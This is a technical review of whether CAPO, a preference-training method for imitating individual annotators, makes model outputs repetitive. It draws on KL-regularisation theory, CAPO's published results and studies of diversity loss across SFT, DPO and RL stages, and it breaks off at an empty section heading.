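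The terse annotator is the more worrying case. Suppose this person writes "Irrelevant." for 15% of items and the other annotators write it for 1%. If we treat all other answers as a single alternative, the ideal model would write "Irrelevant." about 76% of the time even at β = 1, and almost always at β = 0.1.

The composition of the group also matters because it determines *p<sub>o</sub>*. Chen and colleagues warn that a larger pool might contain near-duplicates of the target annotator, and that training against their answers would penalise reasonable variants. A near-duplicate raises *p<sub>o</sub>* for the target's habitual phrasings and so lowers their ratio. The ideal solution then shifts towards whatever still distinguishes the target, even if the target rarely writes it.

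These entropies all measure per-input diversity, which is the diversity of the answers a model might give to one item. Across-input diversity also falls if the same phrasing, such as a stock opening, is distinctive on many items. Greedy decoding could completely hide the change in the first example, because phrasing A is the most probable both before and after training.

### Does staying close to the reference model prevent collapse?

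Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates on one or a few of the many good answers available. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model generates answers, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce those with high rewards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues that the standard RL objective is flawed for language models because it leads to this kind of collapse. A common safeguard is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, and DPO is derived from the same penalty. The annotator formula is the ideal solution under that penalty when the reward is log(*p<sub>a</sub>*/*p<sub>o</sub>*).

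Whether the safeguard works is disputed. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a model would look like if training solved the penalised problem perfectly. They found that the solution itself often has a single dominant answer. For two answers *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> with rewards *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>, it satisfies

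$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R_1-R_2}{\beta}.$$

With β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as probable as another that was equally probable under the reference model. With CAPO's β of 0.1, the same gap makes it only 2.7 times as probable. Two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is why the four rarer phrasings in the second example remained equally likely.

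If one answer has the higher reward and the other is more probable under the reference model, the formula makes them equally probable when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. In the second example, both differences are log 6, so the five phrasings are equally probable at β = 1. Below that value, each distinctive phrasing is more probable than the common one.

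The ICLR 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that, under common settings, the objective causes diversity to collapse regardless of the training algorithm. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same ideal solution. It argues that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the ideal solution does too, so the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

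Both describe the solution correctly, but they mean different things by "collapse". An exponential is never zero, so the penalty preserves every option that the reference model allows, though not necessarily with a useful amount of probability. In the second example, the annotator's most common phrasing keeps a probability of only one in 40 million, so it would almost certainly not appear in a test of 100 items. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) combines the two points by describing the solution as preserving the original model while tilting it exponentially by the reward.

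A possible alternative explanation is the direction in which the penalty measures divergence. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's outputs. As *ARMOR* (2026) explains, it penalises outputs that are unlikely under the reference model but doesn't penalise the trained model if it stops producing likely ones, so the model can narrow to a few familiar answers with little penalty. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs and does penalise this narrowing.

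However, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that forward KL does not solve the problem either. Suppose the best strategy has probability ν under the reference model and its reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least Δ. With a KL penalty of strength β, the other strategies then receive a combined probability of at most β(1 − ν)/Δ. If ν = 0.2, Δ = 1 and β = 0.01, their share falls from 80% to at most 0.8%. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of the rewards matter more than whether the KL is forward or reverse.

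A model that cannot represent the ideal solution may do worse than the formula suggests. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, trained a toy model to write sequences of three symbols, with a reward of 1 if the first and last symbols matched and 0 otherwise. The model chose each symbol by looking only at the one before it, so it could not learn the rule. Nine sequences satisfied the rule, and a model that kept their original proportions would have had an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, and its entropy was 0.22 nats. Other settings of the model came much closer to the original proportions, but the objective gave higher scores to the settings that earned the reward most reliably.

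A low-rank adapter is also a restricted model, so something similar could happen in CAPO. The analogy is loose, though, because DPO learns from fixed pairs, whereas the toy model maximised a reward over its own outputs. The β values aren't comparable either, because the toy reward has a gap of 1 between right and wrong, while the gap between phrasings A and B is only 0.13.

### Collapse through feedback

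Some other theories attribute collapse to how training proceeds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a feedback loop. An RL model learns from its own outputs, so an answer it already gives often is rewarded often and gains probability faster than an equally good but rarer one. In their account, a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it.

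*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the starting model needs at most about six attempts, on average, to produce a best answer. During training, the best answers become exponentially rarer even as the average reward rises. The KL penalty pulls the model back strongly only after most of this decline has occurred. The paper proposes repeatedly replacing the reference model with the latest version of the trained model and using a strong penalty.

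CAPO avoids this loop because people wrote all its pairs before training began. The remedy would also have a drawback for annotator models. Each time the reference model is replaced and training on the same pairs reaches its optimum, the solution gains another factor of (*p<sub>a</sub>*/*p<sub>o</sub>*)<sup>1/β</sup>. Two rounds at β = 0.1 would therefore give the same result as one round at β = 0.05, with phrasing A at 94%.

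Preference training can create a feedback loop if each round compares answers from the latest model. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that such loops can oscillate or lose entropy, depending on how heavily they rely on the model's own answers and how quickly the reference model changes. Using an annotator model's outputs as new training answers for the same annotator would carry that risk.

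### What keeps a real training run away from the optimum

Kim and colleagues note that DPO often misses its optimum because models have limited capacity and optimisation is imperfect. CAPO makes about 50 small updates per adapter, so it probably stops far short of the optimum. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, Chen and colleagues' CAPO outputs were about as close to the annotators' style features as the SFT outputs, or closer. A model at the optimum for β = 0.1 would almost certainly have moved further from those features.

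In the first example, A becomes 23.5 times as probable relative to C at the optimum as it was at the start. If training stopped early, a tenth of the way there on a logarithmic scale, the ratio would rise by a factor of only 1.37. If all the phrasings had moved in the same proportion, the model would match the β = 1 row of the table, with A at 45% and an entropy of 1.05 nats.

In a short run, a smaller β does not necessarily produce a more concentrated model. Each pair's influence on an update is proportional to βσ(−β[*g*(*y<sub>w</sub>*) − *g*(*y<sub>l</sub>*)]), which equals β/2 at the start of training. Reducing β therefore moves the optimum further from the starting model but also weakens the first updates. Many optimisers rescale the updates, which cancels much of this weakening, so it is hard to predict from β alone how far 50 updates will move the model.

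Shared parameters are another restraint, because an adapter uses the same weights for every item and cannot set the probabilities for each item separately. But this also means that if an update makes "The context mentions that" more probable on an item about taxes, it probably does so on an item about a murder too. The model may therefore remain far from the optimum for any single item and still drift towards one opening for all of them.

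### One answer per item and margins without a limit

The derivation assumed finite odds in the data, such as 58 to 42, but each annotator answered each item only once. All of an adapter's pairs for an item therefore have the same chosen answer, which wins every time, so the observed odds are infinite. The loss keeps falling as the gap between *g*(*y<sub>w</sub>*) and *g*(*y<sub>l</sub>*) widens, without ever reaching zero, so no finite gap minimises it.

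Shared parameters also help here, because they make the model treat similar items alike. Over hundreds of items, phrasing A will be the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so the model will learn something closer to the true odds. This protection is weakest for wording that appears only among the chosen answers or only among the rejected ones. If no other annotator in the training pairs writes "Irrelevant.", the data don't limit how far its probability should rise, and a longer run or a higher learning rate could raise it further.

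### Where the lost probability goes

DPO can also lower its loss without making the chosen answer more probable. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss depends only on the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so reducing the rejected answer's probability towards zero is enough.

In one illustration, the chosen answer starts with a probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer with 0.1. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. If the chosen answer rises to 0.9 and the rejected one stays at 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.65. If the chosen answer drops to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.0001, the loss falls to 0.43. In that case, the total probability of all other answers grows from 0.5 to 0.8, although no annotator preferred any of them. Cho and colleagues observed this shift towards answers that were neither chosen nor rejected in their experiments.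 Researchers call the fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement".

Some explanations of displacement focus on similarity between the two answers, because lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the words they share. CAPO pairs answers to the same item, usually with the same or nearly the same label, so many pairs share words. For example, both explanations in the pair about newspaper prices say that the context does not establish the maximum cost.

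Displacement does not necessarily narrow the outputs. Won and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of general instructions and found that the chosen answers became less probable throughout training. They interpret this as smoothing, in which DPO moves probability from the reference model's most probable answers to a wider range of answers. In support, they estimated that the distribution implied by the preferences had higher entropy than the reference model (464 to 696 nats on one dataset, compared with 375). These estimates are rough. They require training an additional model, and in a related experiment the researchers set aside one value as a likely outlier.

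In an annotator model, the displaced probability might spread over many new wordings, or it might settle on a generic sentence that the base model already favoured and that none of the annotators would write. Tracking the log-probabilities of chosen answers during CAPO training would reveal displacement, but finding out whether the lost probability went to one stock phrase or to many would require sampling several outputs for each item.

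## What the annotator experiments show about repetition

Chen and colleagues tested in several ways whether CAPO makes a model easier to recognise as its target annotator, and found reasonable evidence of a small gain. They did not count how often the model's outputs repeat, so their evidence on repetition is indirect, and it is inconsistent across settings.

### Recognisability rises in all four settings

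Each cell gives the SFT result first and the CAPO result second:

| Model and dataset | ImiScore | Judge accuracy | Label or score accuracy | Feature KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, VariErr | 0.859 → 0.888 | 0.300 → 0.328 | 0.638 → 0.627 | 0.084 → 0.081 |
| Llama, VariErr | 0.946 → 0.964 | 0.282 → 0.297 | 0.512 → 0.512 | 0.113 → 0.121 |
| Qwen3, R2 | 0.936 → 0.973 | 0.512 → 0.560 | 0.450 → 0.455 | 0.130 → 0.112 |
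| Llama, R2 | 0.972 → 0.995 | 0.512 → 0.530 | 0.450 → 0.460 | 0.118 → 0.187 |

Higher is better except for Feature KL, the average gap between the human and generated distributions of style features.

Most of the imitation comes from SFT. On VariErr with Qwen3, the best prompting method reached an ImiScore of 0.528, using a prompt with a written profile of the annotator and 50 of the annotator's answers. SFT reached 0.859, and CAPO added only 0.029 to that. If CAPO's outputs turn out to be repetitive, much of the repetition might already be there after SFT.

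On R2 with Qwen3, the same prompting method scored higher than SFT (0.956 compared with 0.936) but had a worse Feature KL (0.246 compared with 0.130). A method can therefore score higher on recognisability while reproducing the person's writing habits less accurately. The CAPO outputs for Llama on R2 likewise have both the highest ImiScore in the table and the worst Feature KL.

To test how much the gains depend on the choice of test items, Chen and colleagues redrew the 100 items with replacement 1,000 times and recalculated ImiScore for each redraw. On R2, CAPO failed to beat SFT in only 1.7% of the redraws for Llama and 2.4% for Qwen3. The evidence from VariErr is much weaker. The average gains there were 0.018 for Llama and 0.029 for Qwen3, while the 95% intervals around the individual scores were 0.12 to 0.15 wide and overlapped almost completely. Redrawing test items also doesn't measure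 how much retraining the adapters would change the scores.

CAPO also scores higher than SFT in all four settings when a language-model judge picks the human answer that each output most resembles. Each setting has 400 test outputs, and CAPO gains between 6 and 19 correct attributions. The judge's own variation is about as large. In a comparison of Qwen3 checkpoints on R2, two entries match to three decimal places on every other measure and are almost certainly the same model, but their judge accuracies are 0.560 and 0.530. This difference of 12 attributions is larger than CAPO's gain over SFT in three of the four settings.

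In a more careful test, where the judge saw the human answers in four different orders, CAPO still matched or beat SFT in 14 of 16 comparisons. For Llama on VariErr, CAPO's average lead was 4.75 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.25 to 7.5. CAPO's advantage is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

### Human raters barely separate CAPO from SFT

Two trained raters also checked the explanations for 50 VariErr items. Each method had produced 200 explanations, one per item for each of the four annotators. The raters marked an explanation as making sense if it was coherent, fitted the item, was compatible with what the annotator had written and resembled the annotator's style and perspective.

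| Rater | CAPO | SFT | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 43.5% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 45.5% | 45.0% |

Both raters ranked CAPO first, but its lead over SFT was only four explanations out of 200 for the first rater and one for the second. The raters disagreed on 33 of the 200 CAPO explanations, so their shared ranking is weak evidence. The second rater also hardly distinguished CAPO from prompting, even though every prompting method has a much lower ImiScore than CAPO on VariErr.

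The instructions told raters to leave generic explanations unmarked, which partly addresses repetition. This rule might catch a stock sentence that ignores the item. It would probably miss a stock frame such as "It is not clear whether…", because the rest of the sentence changes to fit each item and the raters judged explanations individually. The rule also suits the terse annotator poorly, since a generic "Irrelevant." is sometimes the right explanation for that annotator.

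### What the style features reveal about variety

Only one published result directly concerns lexical variety. For Qwen3 on R2, the divergence between the type-token ratio distributions of human and generated text fell from 0.1394 after SFT to 0.1111 after CAPO. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the gain in recognisability did not necessarily come from lower lexical diversity in this setting, but they note that the pattern does not hold for every model and dataset.

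However, the gap can shrink whether variety rises or falls. Suppose that half of an annotator's explanations contain no repeated word. The divergence is about 0.14 if the share in the SFT outputs is either 75% or 25%, and about 0.11 if the share in the CAPO outputs is either 72% or 28%. A fall from 0.14 to 0.11 could thus mean that the share dropped from 75% to 72%, so that more explanations repeat a word, or that it rose from 25% to 28%. It could even mean a drop from 75% to 28%. Telling these cases apart would require the average TTR of the human, SFT and CAPO explanations.

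Length also complicates the result, because a three-word explanation rarely repeats a word and a long one nearly always repeats "the" or "is". In the same setting, the divergence for length in characters fell from 0.1691 to 0.0256. Explanations closer to human length would tend to have a more human TTR even if the model's choice of words had not otherwise changed. Chen and colleagues also calculate TTR separately for each explanation, so a model that answered "Different topics" to all 100 items would have a TTR of 1 every time.

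Some of the 20 features improved and others got worse, which the average does not show. For Qwen3 on VariErr, the divergences for sentence length, modal words (such as "might" and "could") and words about the judgement task fell by a combined 0.18. The total over all 20 features fell by only about 0.07, so the total for the other 17 must have risen by about 0.12.

Llama on R2 is the most worrying setting. Its mean Feature KL rose by 59.3%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to features such as modal words and other discourse markers. We would expect a large rise if the model had narrowed to a few of the annotator's habits and dropped the others, but overusing a habit also increases Feature KL, and the average doesn't show which happened.

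Chen and colleagues also found that CAPO over-corrected length in some settings, making explanations too short or too long compared with the human ones. Overly short explanations are a particular concern for diversity because there are few sensible two-word explanations, so a model that often writes them will probably repeat itself.

### Looser pairs and scores above 1

Chen and colleagues also tried looser pairing rules than the same-label rule for VariErr and the one-point limit for R2. These generally raised ImiScore:

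| Model and dataset | Main rule | Looser rule | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, VariErr | 0.888 | 0.940 | 0.955 |
| Llama, VariErr | 0.964 | 1.006 | 1.008 |
| Qwen3, R2 | 0.973 | 0.988 | 1.002 |
| Llama, R2 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.006 |

For VariErr, the looser rule adds pairs that combine a neutral answer with an entailment or contradiction. For R2, it allows scores to differ by up to three points. With a two-point limit, Llama's result on R2 was 1.001.

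Chen and colleagues read values above 1 as amplified recognisability. The model could be repeating the annotator's favourite phrases too often, or it could have learned to exaggerate the annotator's labels or scores, since training on the looser pairs rewards differences in these and the classifier's embeddings include them. The results for Llama on R2 fit the second explanation fairly well. Without any restriction on pairs, its average error in predicting the annotator's score grew from 1.47 to 1.79 points and exact matches fell from 46.0% to 41.5%, even as ImiScore rose.

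Llama on VariErr does not fit this pattern. In that setting, removing the restriction left label accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.7% compared with 51.2%, and reduced Feature KL from 0.121 to 0.102. A score above 1 can therefore occur alongside a closer match to the annotator's measured habits.

The unrestricted rule also increases the amount of training. Each VariErr adapter gets 685 pairs instead of 425, and each R2 adapter gets 900 instead of 369. With eight pairs per update, an R2 adapter goes from about 46 updates to about 113. Some of the extra recognisability may come from this longer training, which moves the model further from the SFT version.

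ImiScore can't go much higher than these scores, modest as they look. The classifier assigns real groups of 20 explanations an average probability of 0.991 on R2 and 0.951 on VariErr. Even if it assigned every generated group a probability of 1, ImiScore would reach only about 1.01 on R2 and 1.05 on VariErr. A model that slightly overuses a catchphrase and one that writes only that catchphrase could therefore both score close to these limits.

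### Choosing checkpoints by recognisability

Choosing checkpoints by recognisability, a rule with no penalty for repetition, did not consistently find even the most recognisable version of a model. Chen and colleagues compared it with choosing the checkpoint that had the lowest loss on the development items:

| Model and dataset | ImiScore, chosen by recognisability | ImiScore, chosen by loss | Feature KL, chosen by recognisability | Feature KL, chosen by loss |
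|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, VariErr | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.081 | 0.066 |
| Llama, VariErr | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.121 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3, R2 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Llama, R2 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.187 | 0.149 |

In three settings, the checkpoint with the lowest loss was more recognisable on the test items than the one chosen for recognisability. This can happen because the selection rule chooses from only about five similar candidates per adapter, and uses a different classifier and different items from the final test. The judge preferred the checkpoints chosen by recognisability in every setting, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but much of that could be the judge's own variation.

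The effect on style is larger. Choosing the checkpoint by loss gave a lower Feature KL in three of the four settings, and for Llama on R2 it removed more than half of the increase over SFT. Choosing by recognisability seems to have selected the last checkpoint in every setting except Llama on VariErr, since the scores of the selected and last checkpoints match on everything except the judge's verdicts. The checkpoint chosen by loss must then be earlier for at least some annotators. For Llama on R2, the later updates therefore added 0.004 to ImiScore but moved the outputs noticeably further from the annotators' style. Chen and colleagues did not count repeats at any checkpoint, so it is unknown whether these updates also made the outputs more repetitive.

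### Annotators who repeat themselves

The R2 annotator who writes "Different topics" and "The same topic" is the most clearly formulaic, but the other three R2 annotators also reuse phrases. One contrasts what "Q1 asks" with what "Q2 asks", another fills in something close to a form, with entries such as "common_phrase" and "Difference in", and the last often writes that two questions "have a similar meaning". On VariErr, one annotator relies on "not clear whether" and another on "We do not know". An accurate imitation of any of these annotators would therefore have to be somewhat repetitive.

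Formulas like these probably help explain why R2 annotators are easier to recognise. A classifier that uses only surface features identifies the writer of a single R2 explanation 76.7% of the time, compared with 50.2% on VariErr. Chen and colleagues also point to the task format and to differences in how the annotators score. So CAPO's gain is clearest on the dataset where repeating a formula is often right. We can't tell from the R2 scores alone whether the models repeat the formulas as often as the annotators do or more often.

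Variations within a formula might give a better indication. The "same topic" annotator sometimes adds a qualification, for example that two questions have different topics "although both are in the same semantic field". A profile that Qwen3 wrote from 50 of this annotator's answers also lists "similar topic but in different conditions" among the typical wordings. If a model kept "The same topic" and "Different topics" but lost the qualifications, its answers would still sound like the annotator's but give less information about each pair of questions.

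Chen and colleagues' worked examples show that repetition is hard to judge from a few outputs. For a VariErr item about history repeating itself, the SFT model began with "Both the context and the statement suggest that", and the CAPO model began with "The context doesn't mention". Both resemble openings that the wordy VariErr annotator uses elsewhere, but CAPO's is closer to what the annotator wrote for this item. CAPO therefore replaced one template with another that suited the item better.

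An R2 example suggests more varied output from the CAPO model. For a pair of questions about iPhones, the SFT model wrote only "Two different questions.", while the CAPO model explained that one was about the phone's pedometer and the other about the iPhone 6. Chen and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate CAPO's strengths, so they do not show how common such improvements are.

### The missing repetition counts

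Chen and colleagues recommend four diagnostics, but their paper reports only TTR, and only as a distance from the human distribution. It gives no unique-output ratio, repetition rate or self-BLEU for any model or for the annotators. The experiments therefore neither confirm nor rule out the side effect that Chen and colleagues warn about.

The counts would take little work to produce from the generated explanations. Each adapter generated 100 test explanations, for a total of 1,600 for CAPO and 1,600 for SFT across the two models and two datasets. The paper promises code, prompts, evaluation scripts and training configurations. MaiNLP's repository also lists outputs, but it has only one commit and no packaged releases. If the outputs include every test explanation for both methods, anyone could calculate all three missing measures without training a model.

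No follow-up study appears to have done so yet, but Chen and colleagues presented the paper only in late October 2026, at EMNLP in Budapest.

Language models may start out less varied than people. *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (2026) found that models' NLI explanations were longer than human ones but had substantially less stylistic diversity, and these models had not been trained on individual annotators. Some repetition in the CAPO outputs could therefore come from the original model, which is another reason to count repeats in the SFT outputs as well.

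## Where ordinary post-training loses diversity

Nobody has yet counted the repetition in CAPO outputs, but several research groups have measured diversity in ordinary post-training. Ordinary post-training uses SFT, preference training and often reinforcement learning to turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Its example answers and preferences are pooled from many people or models, so the results don't transfer directly to a model of one annotator, but they do suggest where diversity might be lost. In the two studies below that follow a model stage by stage, diversity falls most during SFT, before preference training starts.

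The usual starting point is a study by Kirk and colleagues, released in 2023 and published at a conference in 2024. It compared models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with models further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that score highly under a second model trained on people's choices. RLHF reduced both per-input and across-input diversity. But because the comparison began with SFT models, it could not show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

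Later studies traced the loss of diversity to different stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, from April 2026, cites one that found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing and another that traced the loss to SFT in reasoning tasks. These findings might differ because of the training data as much as the method, and the April study aimed to separate the two effects.

### Three training lines from one base model

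The study uses Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training. All 13 models in the study have about 7 billion parameters and descend from the same base model, along three lines:

| Line | SFT | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Think | 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models | DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then RL |
| Instruct | Starts from the Think SFT model and adds 2.2 million examples from several sources | DPO on about 260,000 pairs, then RL |
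| RL-Zero | None | RL only |

The researchers tested every model on 15 tasks, including summarising, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions about contested values. They used 164 to 817 prompts per task and sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers removed it before measuring anything.

Their main measure of semantic diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of the 16 answers. It is 0 when all the answers have the same embedding and close to 1 when they have little in common. The base model averaged 0.32. The next table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

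| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO therefore removed very different amounts of diversity in the two lines. The researchers attribute this to the Think model having already become so uniform during SFT that little remained for DPO to remove. When the chosen and rejected answers both resemble what the model already writes, DPO has a weak signal to learn from. DPO also removed a smaller share of the remaining diversity in the Think line, about a tenth (4 of 38 points), compared with over a third in the Instruct line (23 of 62). Some of the gap may come from the Instruct line's different preference pairs, which included longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

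The 38% loss for Instruct is relative to the base model, but its SFT started from the Think SFT model, which had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's SFT on broader data raised that to 62%. This is good evidence that broader examples can restore some lost variety, but it does not show what the same examples would have done to a fresh base model. The two lines also ended at almost the same level, so the breadth of the SFT data seems to have affected when the loss happened more than its final size.

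RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity but improved much less than the final Think model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

### More varied words, more similar stories

The results for story writing show how easily a measure of word variety can mislead. These are the figures for the Think line:

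| Stage | Word-level variety | Semantic diversity | Effective number of different stories in 16 | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 6.9 | – |
| SFT | 0.73 | 0.24 | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| DPO | 0.83 | 0.21 | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| RL (final) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 97.3% |

Word-level variety is the number of different sequences of one to five tokens, relative to the number expected in a text of that length. This measure more than tripled while semantic diversity fell by nearly two thirds. The final Instruct model shows the same pattern, with semantic diversity of 0.20 and a win rate of 97.3%.

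Part of the rise in word-level variety may reflect less repetition within each story rather than greater differences between stories. The measure pools all 16 stories for a prompt, so a base model that got stuck repeating a sentence within one story would also score badly. Training that reduced this repetition would raise the score even if it made the stories more alike. A separate measure, which uses an NLI model to check whether one output contradicts another, fell only slightly, from 1.16 to 1.12 (values above 1 mean that contradictions outweigh agreements). The trained models still told stories with incompatible facts, but the stories resembled one another more in overall meaning.

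The high win rates are compatible with this loss of diversity because the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compared individual stories and could not penalise a model for writing much the same story 16 times. The base model was also a weak opponent. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) reports that, in its own story-writing experiments, base models often treated a prompt as a short text to continue instead of a request to fulfil. A win rate of 97% therefore shows that post-training made the stories better, but not that readers prefer a narrow range of stories to a wide range of equally good ones.

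The CAPO judge has the same limitation, and a set of explanations could have a higher type-token ratio and still all make the same point.

### The same order in an older model

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, followed the earlier model OLMo-2-7B through the same stages with a different measure. They showed a second language model several answers to the same prompt, one after another, and recorded how well it could predict the last one. If the answers share a template or an idea, the last one is easy to predict and the score is low. Random text would also be hard to predict, so they multiplied the result by a measure of how plausible each answer is by itself.

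Before running the tests, they registered three predictions: the base model would be more diverse than the SFT model, the SFT model more diverse than the DPO model, and the base model more diverse than the final model. They sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1 and cut the answers for each prompt to a common length. This left 150 prompts from AlpacaEval, which contains general instructions, and 39 from NoveltyBench, which is designed to invite varied answers.

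| Prompts | Base | SFT | DPO | RL (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

Khoriaty and colleagues report that all three predictions held on both sets. SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total drop in diversity on AlpacaEval and nearly two thirds on NoveltyBench, and DPO for most of the rest. Standard measures of word variety and embedding distance also showed a loss on the length-matched answers.

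The share of the diversity loss attributed to SFT may be somewhat too high, because the first drop combines the effects of training and prompt format. The base model received each prompt as plain text, while the later models received it in the chat format they had learned. This difference does not affect the drop from SFT to DPO, which is clear on both sets. The score also depends on which model does the predicting. On sets of human answers labelled as more or less diverse, it was less accurate than a measure based on sentence embeddings.

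### Fine-tuning alone

A loss at the SFT stage could be peculiar to the OLMo recipes. To test SFT by itself, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained six models from different families on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They measured self-BLEU among several answers to the same prompt, on a scale where 100 means complete overlap. The table gives the values before and after SFT:

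| Model | Short stories | Small prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 → 22.5 | 12.7 → 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 → 24.5 | 13.9 → 45.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 → 23.8 | 8.4 → 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 → 22.6 | 12.2 → 44.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 → 22.3 | 31.5 → 44.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 → 24.8 | 17.6 → 46.6 |

Overlap rose in 11 of the 12 cases, often to two or three times its starting value, while a language-model judge gave higher quality scores in all 12. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on short stories. Its developers had already given it extensive post-training, and it kept generating step-by-step reasoning even without an instruction format, which probably explains its high starting overlap.

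Klypa and Cherednichenko used low-rank adapters, as Chen and colleagues did for CAPO. Training only a small adapter evidently does not prevent a model's outputs from becoming less diverse.

One proposed explanation is that SFT on a small dataset reduces diversity in two ways. The model favours the dataset's dominant patterns and neglects rare ones, and it loses some of the range it learned from its original training data. Two losses were tested to check this, one that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts poorly and one that limits how much the model forgets. For Mistral on the small prompts, they lowered self-BLEU from 44.5 to 29.3 and 27.7 respectively, and combining them lowered it to 21.2, with a small loss of quality. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because any loss that kept the model less certain of its next token would probably also reduce overlap between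 outputs.

### Different kinds of DPO

Variants of DPO may not all reduce output diversity equally. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared an SFT model with ordinary DPO, three existing variants and two versions of its own method on 100 prompts. It measured self-BLEU, predictive entropy (how uncertain the model is about each next token) and Distinct-1, another name for the type-token ratio.

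The SFT model had high entropy and low self-BLEU. Ordinary DPO and two of the variants had lower entropy and higher self-BLEU, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a mild concentration on the most probable outputs. The remaining variant, TIS-DPO, which weights tokens by their estimated importance, had the lowest entropy and the highest self-BLEU, but Distinct-1 only partly captured this strong narrowing.

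Their own method, which applies preferences to each token instead of to whole answers, kept entropy and self-BLEU close to favourable levels and raised Distinct-1. This last result deserves some caution because the researchers designed the method they tested. The finding about Distinct-1 doesn't depend on whose method is best, and it matters for CAPO because type-token ratio is the only recommended diagnostic that Chen and colleagues reported.

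### When the lost variety was worth losing

A drop in diversity can be an improvement. Suppose a model gives eight correct answers to a mathematics problem and eight different wrong ones. If training turns all 16 into correct answers, they will be more alike because the mistakes are gone.

The Olmo 3 study estimated how much of the lost diversity was a real narrowing of correct answers and how much came from removing errors. For tasks with checkable answers, the researchers compared the loss of semantic diversity among all 16 answers with the loss among the correct ones only. The share that remained among correct answers was 83% on IFEval, where answers must obey rules about format, and 57% to 64% on mathematics. On two sets of programming problems, it was 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval.

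The estimates are rough. The average values in the study imply that over 60% of the loss on MBPP was real narrowing, and the base model solved so few HumanEval problems that its diversity among correct answers is estimated from a small sample. But the estimates support the idea that removing errors explains much of the loss on some tasks and little of it on others.

An annotator's explanation has no single correct form, but it can fail to fit the item or contradict its own label. If CAPO reduced these failures, its outputs could become less varied without becoming less faithful. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only valid outputs when it defines diversity. For annotator models, one could likewise count repetition only among explanations that a rater accepts.

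Lost diversity is probably harder to justify in CAPO than in ordinary DPO. Ordinary preference pairs teach a model to avoid answers that people considered worse, whereas most of CAPO's rejected answers are valid. A model that stops using their wording therefore usually loses a legitimate way of explaining the item. Some of this loss is intended, since the model is meant to sound like one person, but it is a fault when the target annotator uses the same wording.

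### When DPO adds variety

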